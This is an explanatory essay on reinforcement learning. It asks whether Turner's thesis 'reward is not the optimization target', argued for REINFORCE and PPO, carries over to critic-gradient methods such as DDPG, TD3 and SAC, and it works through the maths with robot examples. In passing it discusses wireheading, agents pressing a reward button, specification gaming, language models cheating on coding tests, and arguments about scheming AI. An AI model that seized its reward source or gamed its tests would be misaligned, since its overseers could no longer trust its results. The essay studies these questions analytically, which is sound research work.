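# Does training an actor through its critic's gradient undermine "reward is not the optimization target"?

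## The claim about reward and the update rule behind it

"Reward is not the optimization target" is a thesis about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, advanced it in a 2022 essay of the same name. Courses and textbooks commonly describe the aim of reinforcement learning as maximizing reward. For example, *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, defines the goal as learning behaviour that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Some writers on AI risk also expected the trained system itself to want reward, so that a capable enough system would seize control of whatever issues it, a failure called wireheading. Turner thought this inference was unjustified. He argued that reward is a signal by which training reshapes a network, and that the network will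 most likely end up caring about things that accompanied reward during training, such as tidy rooms or won games.

He had in mind training with REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and its descendants such as PPO (proximal policy optimization). These algorithms make an action more or less likely according to how well things went afterwards. DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which are common in robotics and other tasks with continuous actions, train a second network (the critic) to predict future reward, then adjust the actor in the direction that increases that prediction. Whether his thesis holds for this second group depends on what exactly it claims and which parts of it rely on the REINFORCE kind of update.

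### Policy, reward, return and critic

Suppose a robot finds a can and must either grab it or pass it by. If it grabs the can, it tries to carry it to a bin one step later. It succeeds eight times in ten and drops the can the other two. The training program gives a reward of 1 when a can lands in the bin and 0 otherwise.

The policy, or actor, is the network that maps the robot's situation (its state) to an action. Here it outputs two probabilities, and at the start of training the robot grabs the can half the time. The reward is the number the program issues after each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted. At a discount of 0.9 per step, grabbing the can and delivering it gives a return of 0.9, because the reward of 1 arrives one step after the grab. Grabbing the can and dropping it gives 0, as does passing by.

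A critic is a learned network that estimates the expected return from taking an action in a given state, written Q(s,a). A perfect critic would value the grab at 0.72, an 80% chance of a return of 0.9, and the pass at 0. A real critic starts out inaccurate and improves with experience. In the usual setup, the policy receives the robot's view of the corridor as input but none of these numbers. The reward goes to the program that adjusts the policy's weights.

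Here, a policy is "trained toward" the quantity whose gradient its training updates follow. The trained policy "pursues" whatever it reliably steers for when the candidate goals require different actions, for instance when the robot could get the reward without moving the can. In a footnote to his essay, Turner credits an earlier post, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with much the same distinction: reward optimizes the agent, which need not be optimizing for reward.

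### The REINFORCE update

The designer wants to adjust the policy's weights, written θ, so that the expected return goes up. With R(a) for the average return after action a, and π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to that action, the quantity to raise is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) · R(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions. Its gradient, the direction in weight space in which it climbs fastest, is Σ ∇π(a) · R(a). A program cannot estimate this sum directly by letting the robot act and averaging, because the terms do not carry the probabilities with which the robot acts. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a) repairs this. Since ∇π(a)/π(a) equals ∇log π(a), the gradient becomes

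∇J = Σ π(a) · R(a) · ∇log π(a).

Now every term carries the weight π(a), so the sum is an average over actions the policy itself takes, and the program can estimate it by letting the robot act and recording what happens. OpenAI's teaching text *Intro to Policy Optimization* extends the derivation to whole sequences of states and actions. The terms for how the environment behaves drop out because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. The program can therefore use the reward number it gets back without a model of how the corridor, the bin or the reward rule responds to a small change in an action.

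One sampled action then gives one update:

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇log π(a|s).

Here α is the learning rate, G is the return that followed the action, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return in that state. The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. Statisticians call this factor the score, so updates of this form are called score-function updates.

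Suppose the robot's policy has a single weight θ and grabs the can with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 it grabs half the time. When it grabs, ∇log π is 1 minus the probability of grabbing, or 0.5. When it passes, ∇log π is the negative of the probability of grabbing, or −0.5. Let the step size be 0.5 and the baseline 0.36, the true average return at θ = 0 (half of 0.72).

In the first case, the robot grabs the can and is rewarded for delivering it, so G = 0.9. The update is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.36) × 0.5 = 0.135, which raises the weight from 0 to 0.135 and the probability of grabbing from 50% to about 53.4%.

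In an unrewarded episode, the robot passes by, so G = 0. The update is 0.5 × (0 − 0.36) × (−0.5) = 0.09. Because the return is below the baseline, training makes passing less likely, and the probability of grabbing rises from 50% to about 52.2%. Without a baseline, this episode would have changed nothing, because the update would have been multiplied by the return of 0.

The same rule also makes grabbing less likely when the robot grabs the can and drops it, although grabbing is the better action. The return is again 0 and the update is −0.09. Each update depends on what happened in that episode, so a single update can be in the wrong direction, and only the average over many episodes is in the right one. In this example, delivered grabs (40% of episodes), dropped grabs (10%) and passes (50%) contribute 0.054, −0.009 and 0.045 to the average. These add up to 0.09, which equals the exact gradient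 of the expected return times the step size.

The baseline does not change this average. OpenAI proves this from the fact that the probabilities of all actions always sum to one. Their gradients therefore sum to zero, so any term that depends only on the state cancels out on average. The baseline does change the variance of the updates. In the robot's case, the updates without a baseline also average 0.09, but their variance is three times as large.

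Other replacements for the return also leave the average update unchanged. One can count only the rewards that come after the action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. One can also use the true expected return from that state and action, or the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Practical systems estimate these quantities with a learned network, trained to minimize its squared error against the returns that the robot actually collected. A REINFORCE-like method may well contain a learned value estimate, then, but the estimate is a single number that scales the step, as the return did before. DDPG and its relatives instead differentiate the critic with respect to the action and pass that gradient back into the actor's weights (the pathwise update).

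### Reward as a multiplier on the learning rate

The update Δθ = α(G − b) · ∇log π(a|s) has a second reading, in which α(G − b) is a single number that multiplies the gradient ∇log π(a|s). The gradient gives the direction, which depends on the action taken and the current weights but not on the reward. The multiplier was 0.27 for the delivered grab and −0.18 for the pass. On this reading, reward sets the size of the learning rate for each piece of experience and whether the step runs forwards or backwards.

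Turner relied on this learning-rate reading in a later memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). The memo is mainly a criticism of the counting argument for scheming AI, which infers that training will probably produce schemers because more of the possible systems scheme than do not. Turner used the reading in a side example, where he criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximize reward, and he explained it only in a footnote. In the discussion beneath the memo, a commenter explained it more fully. This was apparently Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay. He pointed to an equation in Williams's 1992 paper in which the reward, less a baseline, multiplies the learning rate. He added that the rewards for a batch of experience serve as the weights in a linear combination,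 so they determine how much each recorded episode's gradient contributes to the sum.

REINFORCE closely resembles supervised learning. In imitation learning, a network trains on demonstrations by raising the log-probability of each demonstrated action, with equal weight on each. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. In these terms, REINFORCE is imitation of one's own past behaviour, with positive weight on the parts that went better than expected and negative weight on the parts that went worse.

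Treating reward as a multiplier on the learning rate is exact for a single REINFORCE step, since it only regroups the terms of a product. People in the same thread disagreed about how much follows from this. One objected that modern algorithms multiply by an advantage or value estimate instead of the reward. In this person's view, that estimate is meant to capture an action's effect on the sum of all future rewards, and methods that use it try to maximize that sum more consistently than plain REINFORCE does. Turner had acknowledged part of this in a footnote. He says there that the difference between a learning rate proportional to reward and one proportional to advantage is important, and that he left it out because his audience was not fully technical. Another participant, who had taught the subject, replied that many alignment researchers had known the multiplier picture years earlier,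 and that a shallow grasp of it can lead to the opposite mistake of believing that such training can never produce a system that plans and optimizes.

The sums above support the objectors on one point. Each step is a scaled push toward or away from an action, and the average of all such steps is the gradient of the expected return. So someone who says "reward only scales the learning rate" and someone who says "REINFORCE trains the policy toward expected return" can agree on everything about the algorithm. Neither description is enough to predict what the trained robot will do when a button in the corridor gives the reward without the can.

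The question can't be answered from the loss function of a REINFORCE program either, because, as OpenAI warns, this loss does not measure performance. The program computes it by multiplying log-probabilities by returns. Its gradient equals the policy gradient (with the sign reversed) only at the current weights and on data that the current policy has just collected. Lowering the loss further on the same batch can make performance collapse.

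### What Turner claimed

The 2022 essay describes two senses in which reward is not the target. In 2025, Turner looked back at the essay and separated three claims. He had decided that a third, about definitions, ran throughout the essay without its own heading.

The definitional claim is that nothing in the meaning of "reward" or "reinforcement learning" makes reward the goal of the trained system. Turner blamed the word "reward" itself, which suggests pleasure, and proposed reading it as "cognition-updater" throughout the literature. An appendix to *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes standard works that describe the agent's job as maximizing long-run reinforcement. The 2024 memo offers a guess that this convention began with control theorists of the 1950s, who reasonably spoke of minimizing cost in their own problems, and that reinforcement learning researchers adopted it before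 Bostrom brought it into the literature on AI risk in 2014.

The second claim is that in realistic settings reward functions do not represent goals. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. Many practitioners read a reward function the same way, so they take a reward of 1 for a can in the bin to mean that a binned can is worth 1 more than a can on the floor. Turner instead treats a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, a rule for when to strengthen which behaviour. His most prominent example is reward shaping, where designers add rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning. They might give the robot 0.1 for turning toward a can because of its effect on the learner, not because they think a robot facing a can is good in itself.

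The third claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal. Turner defines a reward optimizer by its behaviour, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers the reward without the task to the task without the reward. His example is a choice between getting the reward for eating pizza without eating it and eating the pizza without getting the reward. The robot could be tested with a choice between pressing a button that issues the reward of 1 while the can stays on the floor and carrying the can to the bin with the reward switched off. A reward optimizer would press the button. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent does not have to represent reward internally or search for ways to get it.

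Training behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a policy is a reward optimizer. As long as reward arrives exactly when a can lands in the bin, a robot that pursues reward and a robot that pursues clean corridors act alike. Exploiting a flaw in the reward does not necessarily make an agent a reward optimizer either. Suppose the robot learned to tip cans out of the bin and put them back, collecting a reward each time. Turner calls such behaviour specification gaming, where a system finds an unintended way to earn a high score, and distinguishes it from wanting the score for its own sake. On his understanding of the third claim, the fact that language models cheat on coding tests does not by itself refute it, though the two kinds of motive can be hard to tell apart from outside.

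Turner based his 2022 prediction on the update mechanism. In his example, a human presses a button to issue reward whenever a robot bins some trash. While the robot works, its policy is presumably processing trash, floors and bins, so the updates strengthen heuristics about them. Later the robot may come to model the fact that the button drives its training. It could then reason that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing. But nothing in its history has given it a motive to want that, and if it cares about binned trash, becoming a button-presser would defeat its purpose. In response to the suggestion that early agents might think "if binning this trash leads to reward, bin it" and have that thought reinforced, Turner asked why the thought would not equally be "if binning this trash leads to the wall being blue", in a room with blue walls.

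Turner accepted that reward-seeking is possible and described one route to it. If an agent already acts on thoughts such as "this will be rewarding", training will strengthen those thoughts along with the rest, and the agent will become more of a reward optimizer over time. He expected capable agents to have some secondary, weaker values around reward, as he thinks many people do. A separate argument rests on the rewards an agent never happens to collect while exploring. Turner originally also argued that reward-seeking would have to take root early in training, when a system knows nothing of reward. He later dropped this argument for language models, which have already learned the concept from human text before reinforcement learning begins.

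### Two corrections

In the first version of his essay, Turner's central slogan was that reward reinforces antecedent computations, meaning that it strengthens whatever processing led up to it. On 15 November 2022, he wrote in a note that this is not true in general of policy gradient methods, and he changed the text to say, more carefully, that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

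The robot example shows why the first version fails. Suppose the robot's inclination to grab depends on two features: whether a can is in view, with a weight of 0.5, and whether the wall is blue, with a weight of 0. In a corridor with blue walls, the robot sees a can and grabs it with probability 0.62. The wall has no influence on that decision. The robot then delivers the can and collects its reward. The gradient of the log-probability is the same for both weights because both features were present, so both weights rise by the same amount (about 0.085, with the step size from before and a baseline equal to the average return). Afterwards, blue walls make the robot more likely to grab, although no computation about walls helped earn the reward. The same problem appears in the earlier example of the pass, where, with a baseline in place, an unrewarded pass made grabbing more likely even though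 the robot had not grabbed anything.

The gradient strengthens whatever would have made the action more probable, whether or not it contributed at the time. This weakens the 2022 argument somewhat. Updates can build up a computation that had been idle, so even if no thoughts about reward occurred, it does not strictly follow that none can have been reinforced. Turner can fall back on a weaker premise. In a footnote, he concedes that the claim that reward reinforces existing thoughts is ultimately a claim about how updates depend on the network's current weights. He thinks it is easier to extend abstractions already in use than to create new ones. For example, an animal that runs from wolves learns quickly to run from bears. He also cites work on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of which behaviours a gradient step changes most readily, which suggests that networks learn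 faster along lines similar to what they have already learned. This is an empirical tendency, as the example of the wall suggests. A feature the network already computes can gain influence in a single step, even if nothing has depended on it so far. If a policy computes anything that correlates with reward, the algebra of REINFORCE does not prevent the policy from coming to rely on it.

The second correction concerns scope. A note dated 18 September 2023, at the head of *Reward is not the optimization target*, limits the post to "the model-free policy gradient setting, including algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE". Model-free means that the agent does not learn a model of its environment and plan with it. PPO refines REINFORCE by using advantages as weights and by limiting how far a batch of experience can move the policy. This setting is still broad. It includes a common way of training language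 models with human feedback, in which a learned reward model scores the model's answers and policy-gradient steps follow from the scores. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithms that popularized this technique for language models were of this kind, including PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

The note is less clear than it looks about whether it covers DDPG, TD3 and SAC. All three are model-free, and DDPG stands for "deep deterministic policy gradient", so a literal reading could include them. But the two algorithms Turner names both use score-function updates, and his arguments about strengthening sampled behaviour fit those updates. A reading based on those arguments would exclude the other three, or at least leave their case open.

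Turner had called Bostrom's description of reinforcement learning nonsense. In the thread under the 2024 memo, a commenter replied that Bostrom had stated which algorithms he meant: those that gradually build an evaluation function, assigning values to states or state-action pairs, like the programs that learned backgammon by improving their estimates of board positions. Such an evaluation function is effectively a critic. A refutation based on REINFORCE alone therefore does not apply to the algorithms Bostrom described, though this does not show that he was right about what these systems would come to want.

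### Which claims depend on the update rule

In a short section of the 2022 essay, Turner wrote that the choice of algorithm might matter for the claim about trained systems. He had started with model-free methods and had since considered a few model-based ones. He thought the main lessons carried over, but that the setup would substantially affect which values agents develop. For instance, training on a broad range of tasks could favour reward-related cognition, since reward is what mazes and sonnets have in common, though it would equally favour agents that simply solve mazes and write sonnets. He allowed that some reinforcement learning algorithm might produce agents that tend toward reward optimization in the limit. He added that such an algorithm would solve one part of the alignment problem in its literal form, namely finding a policy that optimizes the signal its designers chose.

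He wrote that the claim that reward functions do not represent goals should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates to the network. The definitional claim doesn't need this condition, because an update rule can't change whether a word's meaning settles what a trained network pursues. If some algorithm did reliably produce reward optimizers, that would be a fact about the algorithm, which someone would have to establish by argument or experiment.

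So only Turner's prediction could be affected by the difference between REINFORCE and DDPG, and he hedges it with "might". DDPG does use reward to compute updates, as his second claim requires, but only indirectly. The reward trains the critic, and the critic's gradient trains the actor. Reward therefore can't be described as a multiplier on the actor's learning rate, because the actor's update contains no sampled return and the critic supplies a direction as well as a size.

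## How a critic's gradient trains an actor

DDPG, the earliest of the three algorithms, was designed to handle continuous actions. Q-learning, an older family of methods, has no separate actor. It learns a critic and picks the action with the highest estimate, which is easy when there are only a few actions. But the torque on a robot's joint can take any value in a range, and finding the best one would require a new search at every time step. Dividing the range into a few settings does not help much. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 2,187 possible actions. DDPG replaces this search with an actor that outputs one action for each state.

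### One training step of DDPG

Suppose that when the corridor robot sees a can, it now chooses how far to extend its arm, in metres, and how hard to grip, as a fraction of its full force. A very small actor computes both numbers from a single input z, which describes the can's position and equals 0.5 here. The reach is θ₁z and the grip is θ₂z. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.8, the robot reaches 0.5 m and grips with 0.4 of its full force.

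The program adds random noise to these outputs before the robot acts. Without the noise, the robot would always do the same thing in the same state, and the critic would have little data on whether a different action would have been better. The program stores each experience in the replay buffer as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suppose on one earlier attempt the robot reached 0.4 m and gripped at 0.3. It picked up the can and got a reward of 0, and the next state was the robot standing at the bin with the can in its gripper.

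The program then updates the critic. It draws a batch of records from the buffer and calculates a target for each one:

y = r + γ · Q′(s′, μ′(s′)).

Here r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the next state and μ is the actor. Q′ and μ′ are copies of the critic and the actor, and after every step the program moves each copy a thousandth of the way toward the current network. The copies keep the target steady while the critic changes. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor without them in many environments.

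In the robot's record the reward is 0. If the copied critic's estimate at the bin is 0.6, the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Suppose the critic's own estimate for the recorded reach and grip was 0.65. The program changes the critic's weights to reduce the squared gap between the estimate and the target, and the estimate falls to 0.61. Reward enters through records like the one in which the can lands in the bin. There the reward is 1 and nothing follows, so the target is 1. Over many updates, that value spreads back to earlier states.

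Last comes the actor. The program freezes the critic's weights and changes only the actor's:

Δθ = α · ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s).

The factor ∇ₐQ is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. The factor ∇μ is the slope of the action with respect to the actor's weights. Suppose that in this state the critic's estimate has become

Q = 0.7 − (reach − 0.7)² − 0.5 · (grip − 0.3)².

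At the actor's current action, the slope of the critic's estimate is 0.4 for the reach and −0.1 for the grip, so the estimate would rise with a longer reach and a slightly softer grip. Each output changes by z = 0.5 per unit change in its weight, so a step size of 0.5 raises θ₁ by 0.1 and lowers θ₂ by 0.025. The next time the robot is in this state, it will reach 0.55 m and grip at about 0.39, and the critic's estimate for its action will be about 0.674, up from 0.655.

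The actor's step takes only the state from each record and replaces the recorded action with the one the actor would choose now. If someone overwrote every reward in the batch after the critic's update, the actor's step would be the same, but an error in the critic's slope would change it even if every recorded reward were correct.

The reward rule doesn't need a slope either. The reward depends only on whether the can is in the bin, so a slightly longer reach usually leaves it unchanged. But the chance of a successful delivery varies gradually with the reach, and the critic's estimate can follow that chance.

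### One number or one for each part of the action

REINFORCE would handle the same situation differently. It needs a policy that acts at random, so suppose the robot draws its reach and grip from bell curves centred on 0.5 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. It reaches 0.6 m, grips at 0.5, and delivers the can for a return of 0.9. If the true expected return has the same shape as the critic's estimate above, this policy's average return is 0.64. REINFORCE multiplies a push toward the action just taken by the difference, 0.26, so the reach and the grip both go up by the same amount, even though a softer grip would have been better. If the robot had dropped the can, the multiplier would have been −0.64 and both would have gone down.

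The single number is for the reach and grip together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Over many attempts the mistaken pushes cancel, and in this example the average push is again 0.4 for the reach and −0.1 for the grip. DDPG gets both numbers from one pass through the critic. The critic's gradient has one component for each component of the action, and the chain rule turns these into a change for every weight in the actor. For a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, the gradient has 21 components for every state in the batch.

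The actor can therefore move toward an action the robot has never tried. The critic's estimate in the example peaks at a reach of 0.7 m. Even if the robot has never reached farther than 0.6 m, repeated gradient steps will carry the actor past that point, because the critic's fitted function slopes upward there. REINFORCE can also make untried actions more likely, since shifting a bell curve raises the probability of every action on that side. But REINFORCE bases each update on an outcome that actually happened, while DDPG relies on the critic's extrapolation from nearby actions. If a reach of 0.7 m knocks the can over, the actor will keep moving toward it until the robot tries it and the critic learns from the failure.

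### The deterministic policy gradient theorem

Following the slope of Q looks risky even with a perfect critic. A change in the actor also changes which states the robot ends up in, and the update ignores this. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that it can safely do so. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, the gradient of the expected return is

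∇J = E[ ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], evaluated at a = μ(s),

where the average E runs over the states that the current policy visits, with later visits discounted. This is the DDPG step, averaged over states. Researchers had previously believed that such a gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment. Silver and colleagues also showed that it is the limit of the ordinary score-function gradient as the randomness in the policy shrinks to zero.

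The theorem holds for the current policy's true Q, but DDPG has only an estimate. Silver and colleagues warn that with an approximate critic the update may not follow the true gradient, or even point uphill. They describe a class of critics that avoids this problem. The slope of such a critic with respect to the action is a linear function of the actor's gradient, and its weights minimize the error in that slope, whereas ordinary training minimizes the error in the value. Their algorithms met the second condition only approximately, because unbiased samples of the true slope are hard to get.

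DDPG drops both conditions. Its critic is a general neural network fitted to values, and its states come from a replay buffer filled by earlier versions of the policy. The formula for learning from such data also omits a term from the exact gradient. So the theorem gives good reason to expect DDPG to work, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular step improves the policy.

The gain can be large in practice. Silver and colleagues set up a one-step problem in which reward was highest when every component of the action equalled 4, and tested actions with 10, 25 and 50 components. They compared their deterministic method with an algorithm that also learned a critic but used its output as the multiplier in a score-function update. The deterministic method's advantage grew with the number of components and reached several orders of magnitude at 50. They also trained a simulated octopus arm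 with 20 action dimensions to strike a target, and all ten training runs converged to a good solution.

### Random policies

The chain rule needs the slope of the action with respect to the actor's weights. It isn't obvious what that means when the action is a random draw. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, solved this by separating out the randomness, a device called reparameterization. The program draws a noise value η from a fixed distribution and computes the action as

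a = μ(s) + σ(s) · η.

Once η is fixed, the action is an ordinary function of the actor's weights. If the robot's average reach μ is 0.5 m, σ is 0.1 m and η is 1, the robot reaches 0.6 m. The critic's slope at that point is 0.2, and the program passes it back to both μ and σ. The actor therefore learns both its average reach and how much to vary it.

Heess and colleagues built a family of algorithms called stochastic value gradients (SVG) on this idea. SVG(0) passes back the slope of a critic Q(s,a) and is the stochastic-policy counterpart of the deterministic gradient. SVG(1) differentiates the immediate reward and a critic's value for the next state, using a learned model of the environment to work out how the action affects that state. SVG(∞) has no critic and passes gradients back through the model along a whole recorded episode.

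An actor's pathwise update can include the gradient of the reward function as a term, as it does in SVG(1) and SVG(∞). DDPG and SVG(0) have no such term because Q(s,a) already includes an estimate of the immediate reward.

The choice of method affects how much the actor's training depends on the critic. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Heess and colleagues shrank the critic's first layer from 200 units to 100 and then 50. The deterministic method, which gets its whole gradient from the critic, lost more performance than SVG(1) did. They suggest that SVG(1)'s learned environment model made up for some of what the smaller critic could not represent.

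### What TD3 and SAC change

TD3 keeps DDPG's actor update but changes the training around it. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, train two critics and use the smaller of their estimates in the target, because the critic in DDPG tends to overestimate. They also update the actor less often than the critics so that the estimates can settle first. The usual ratio is one actor update for every two critic updates, according to *Merging Deterministic Policy Gradient Estimations with Varied Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019). They add a little clipped noise to the action in the target so that the critics assign similar values to similar actions. The actor follows the gradient of only one of the two critics.

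SAC, or soft actor-critic, changes the objective as well. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reward the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still doing the task. They measure the randomness by the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The actor then climbs

Q(s, a) − T · log π(a|s),

where T, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. The log term is lower for improbable actions, so subtracting it favours a spread-out policy. For a fixed critic, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T). With the critic from the robot example and T = 0.02, that policy would centre its reach on 0.7 m with a standard deviation of 0.1, whereas a DDPG actor would settle on 0.7 m exactly.

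The entropy bonus affects the actor in two ways. First, it appears in the actor's own objective, where the program can differentiate it directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) gives such a gradient for SVG(0), with one term containing the critic's slope and the other the gradient of the entropy. Second, SAC adds the entropy of later actions to the critic's targets, so even a perfect SAC critic would estimate future reward plus future entropy. The actor's objective therefore matches the expected return only as T approaches zero. DDPG and TD3 have no entropy term.

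### Current use

These methods remain in use, especially for robots. *FastTD3* (2025) combines TD3 with many parallel simulations, very large batches and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. It solves humanoid control tasks that earlier algorithms took tens of hours to solve or failed to solve. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses FastTD3 and a similar version of SAC to train full-body walking for two humanoid robots, with simulated pushes every one to three seconds. In those experiments, averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the smaller one, which is the best-known change TD3 introduced.

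*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPPO, a newer algorithm that has no replay buffer and trains the critic only on experience the current policy has just collected. The actor then follows the critic's gradient, with an entropy bonus as in SAC. The critic is accurate only near the data, so REPPO also limits how far each round of updates can move the actor from the policy that collected that data. If the actor moves past the limit, its loss switches to a penalty that pulls it back.

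REPPO was tested on 23 simulated control tasks and 8 manipulation tasks. In a timed comparison where both algorithms converged on most tasks in about 600 to 800 seconds, its returns were about 33% higher than PPO's. About 80% of REPPO runs reached a high performance threshold and never fell below it again, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than PPO's.

Pathwise training is harder for policies that build up an action over several steps, as diffusion models do, because the critic's gradient has to pass back through the whole generation process (*VINE*, 2026).

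### The estimator and the signal

DDPG differs from REINFORCE in two ways. It uses a different estimator, the calculation that turns a score into a change in the actor's weights, and it takes its score from a learned critic instead of the reward itself. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) survey both estimators, score-function (used by REINFORCE) and pathwise (used by DDPG), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, and both apply well beyond reinforcement learning. Either estimator can work with the reward itself or with a learned estimate.

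| | The signal is the reward itself | The signal is a learned estimate of the return |
|---|---|---|
| **Score-function update** | REINFORCE: the sampled return multiplies ∇log π | Actor-critic with a learned Q: the critic's output multiplies ∇log π |
| **Pathwise update** | Backpropagation through a known, differentiable reward and a model of the environment | DDPG, TD3, SAC: the critic's slope with respect to the action passes into the actor |

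The two off-diagonal cells help tell the features apart because each has only one of them. In the upper right, the program replaces REINFORCE's sampled return with the critic's estimate, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) presents as a standard form of actor-critic training. The actor then depends on a learned network and its errors, but it gets one number per action and no slope. In the lower left, the actor gets a slope without a critic. This requires a model of how actions change the state and a reward function that the program can differentiate, such as one based on the distance between the gripper and the can.

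Voelcker and colleagues changed one feature of REPPO at a time. In one variant, they kept the learned critic but used its output only as a multiplier on ∇log π, which moves the algorithm from the lower right cell to the upper right. In another, they used PPO's objective inside the same framework. The first variant did much better than the second, which did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. This suggests that a good part of REPPO's advantage comes from having a learned Q, whichever estimator uses it.

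PPO also has a critic, but PPO belongs mainly in the upper left because its critic's estimate, V(s), serves mostly as the baseline. V(s) does not take an action as input, so it has no slope the actor could follow to change its action. PPO does lean a little to the right, because a common estimate of the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), uses the critic's value for the next state in place of all the rewards after the first. *Flowing Through States* (2026) uses this estimate to train its critic.

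Developers mostly train text-generating models with score-function updates because these models pick each word from a fixed list, and a word can't be changed slightly to follow a critic's gradient. The score-function estimator works for both discrete and continuous choices, according to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

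## Where the two kinds of update agree and where they differ

REINFORCE scales a push toward the action it sampled, while DDPG follows the slope of a critic. But if both use the same smooth Q and the policy samples its actions from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, their average effect on the actor is identical. Any difference must then come from variance in individual steps, errors in the critic, or the states used for training.

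### Why the averages are equal

Suppose the policy chooses one number a, such as how far to reach. The actor outputs a mean μ, and a is drawn from a normal distribution π(a) with that mean and a fixed standard deviation σ. Both methods are meant to increase the average of Q(a) over this distribution. The actor's weights affect that average only through μ, so it is enough to compare how the two methods estimate the average's slope with respect to μ.

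The slope of log π(a) with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², so the score-function estimate from one draw is Q(a) · (a − μ)/σ². In the pathwise method, the action is a = μ + σ · η, where η is the noise. Raising μ raises a by the same amount, so the pathwise estimate from one draw is the slope Q′(a).

The link between them is a property of the bell curve, whose slope with respect to a is

π′(a) = −(a − μ)/σ² · π(a).

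The average of the score-function estimate is therefore −∫ Q(a) π′(a) da. Integration by parts moves the derivative from π to Q:

−∫ Q(a) π′(a) da = −[Q(a) π(a)] + ∫ Q′(a) π(a) da = E[Q′(a)].

The term in square brackets is the difference between Q · π at plus and minus infinity. It vanishes because the bell curve falls to zero far faster than any ordinary Q grows. The remaining term is the average of the pathwise estimate.

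Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma, and *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) derives it by the same steps. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) applies it to the Q of a Gaussian policy. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) uses a version of it to re-derive the link Silver and colleagues found between the score-function and deterministic gradients.

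Both methods then multiply their estimate by ∇μ(s), the gradient of the actor's output with respect to its weights, so the equality holds for every weight in the network. In the earlier example, a REINFORCE step strengthened the weight on blue walls even though the walls had played no part in the decision. A pathwise step with the same Q would change that weight by the same amount on average, because the change depends on whether the wall feature is active, not on which estimator is used.

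The identity also allows mixtures of the two updates. *Action-depedent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity* (2017) splits Q into φ, which it differentiates with respect to the action, and the remainder Q − φ, to which it applies the score function. The expected update is the same for any smooth φ. Setting φ to zero gives the score-function update, and setting it equal to Q gives the pathwise one.

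The proof needs Q to be smooth. Suppose Q is 1 for actions above 1 and 0 below, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The true gradient with respect to μ is about 0.24, because raising μ makes actions above 1 more likely. The score-function estimate has this average, but the pathwise estimate is 0 on every draw because Q is flat on both sides of the jump. A neural-network critic trained on such data would fit a steep ramp in place of the jump. With that ramp as Q, the two estimates have the same average again, but nearly all of the pathwise signal would come from the few draws that land on the ramp.

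### The worked numbers

Let Q(a) = −(a − 2)², so that the best action is 2, and let the policy draw a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a policy with mean μ and the same variance, the average of Q is −(μ − 2)² − 1. At μ = 0 this average is −5 and its slope is 4, so both methods should raise the mean, with slope estimates that average 4.

From a single draw a, the plain score function gives the estimate −(a − 2)² · a. With the average return of −5 as the baseline, the estimate becomes (5 − (a − 2)²) · a. The pathwise method gives 4 − 2a.

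| Action drawn | Q(a) | Score function, no baseline | Score function, baseline −5 | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −9 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average over all draws** | −5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Variance of one draw** | | 87 | 42 | 4 |

The averages in the table are taken over the whole bell curve, not just the four draws shown. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to 1 would take 87 draws with the plain score function, 42 with the baseline and 4 with the pathwise method. A different constant baseline would help only a little, because the best one, −7, still leaves a variance of 38.

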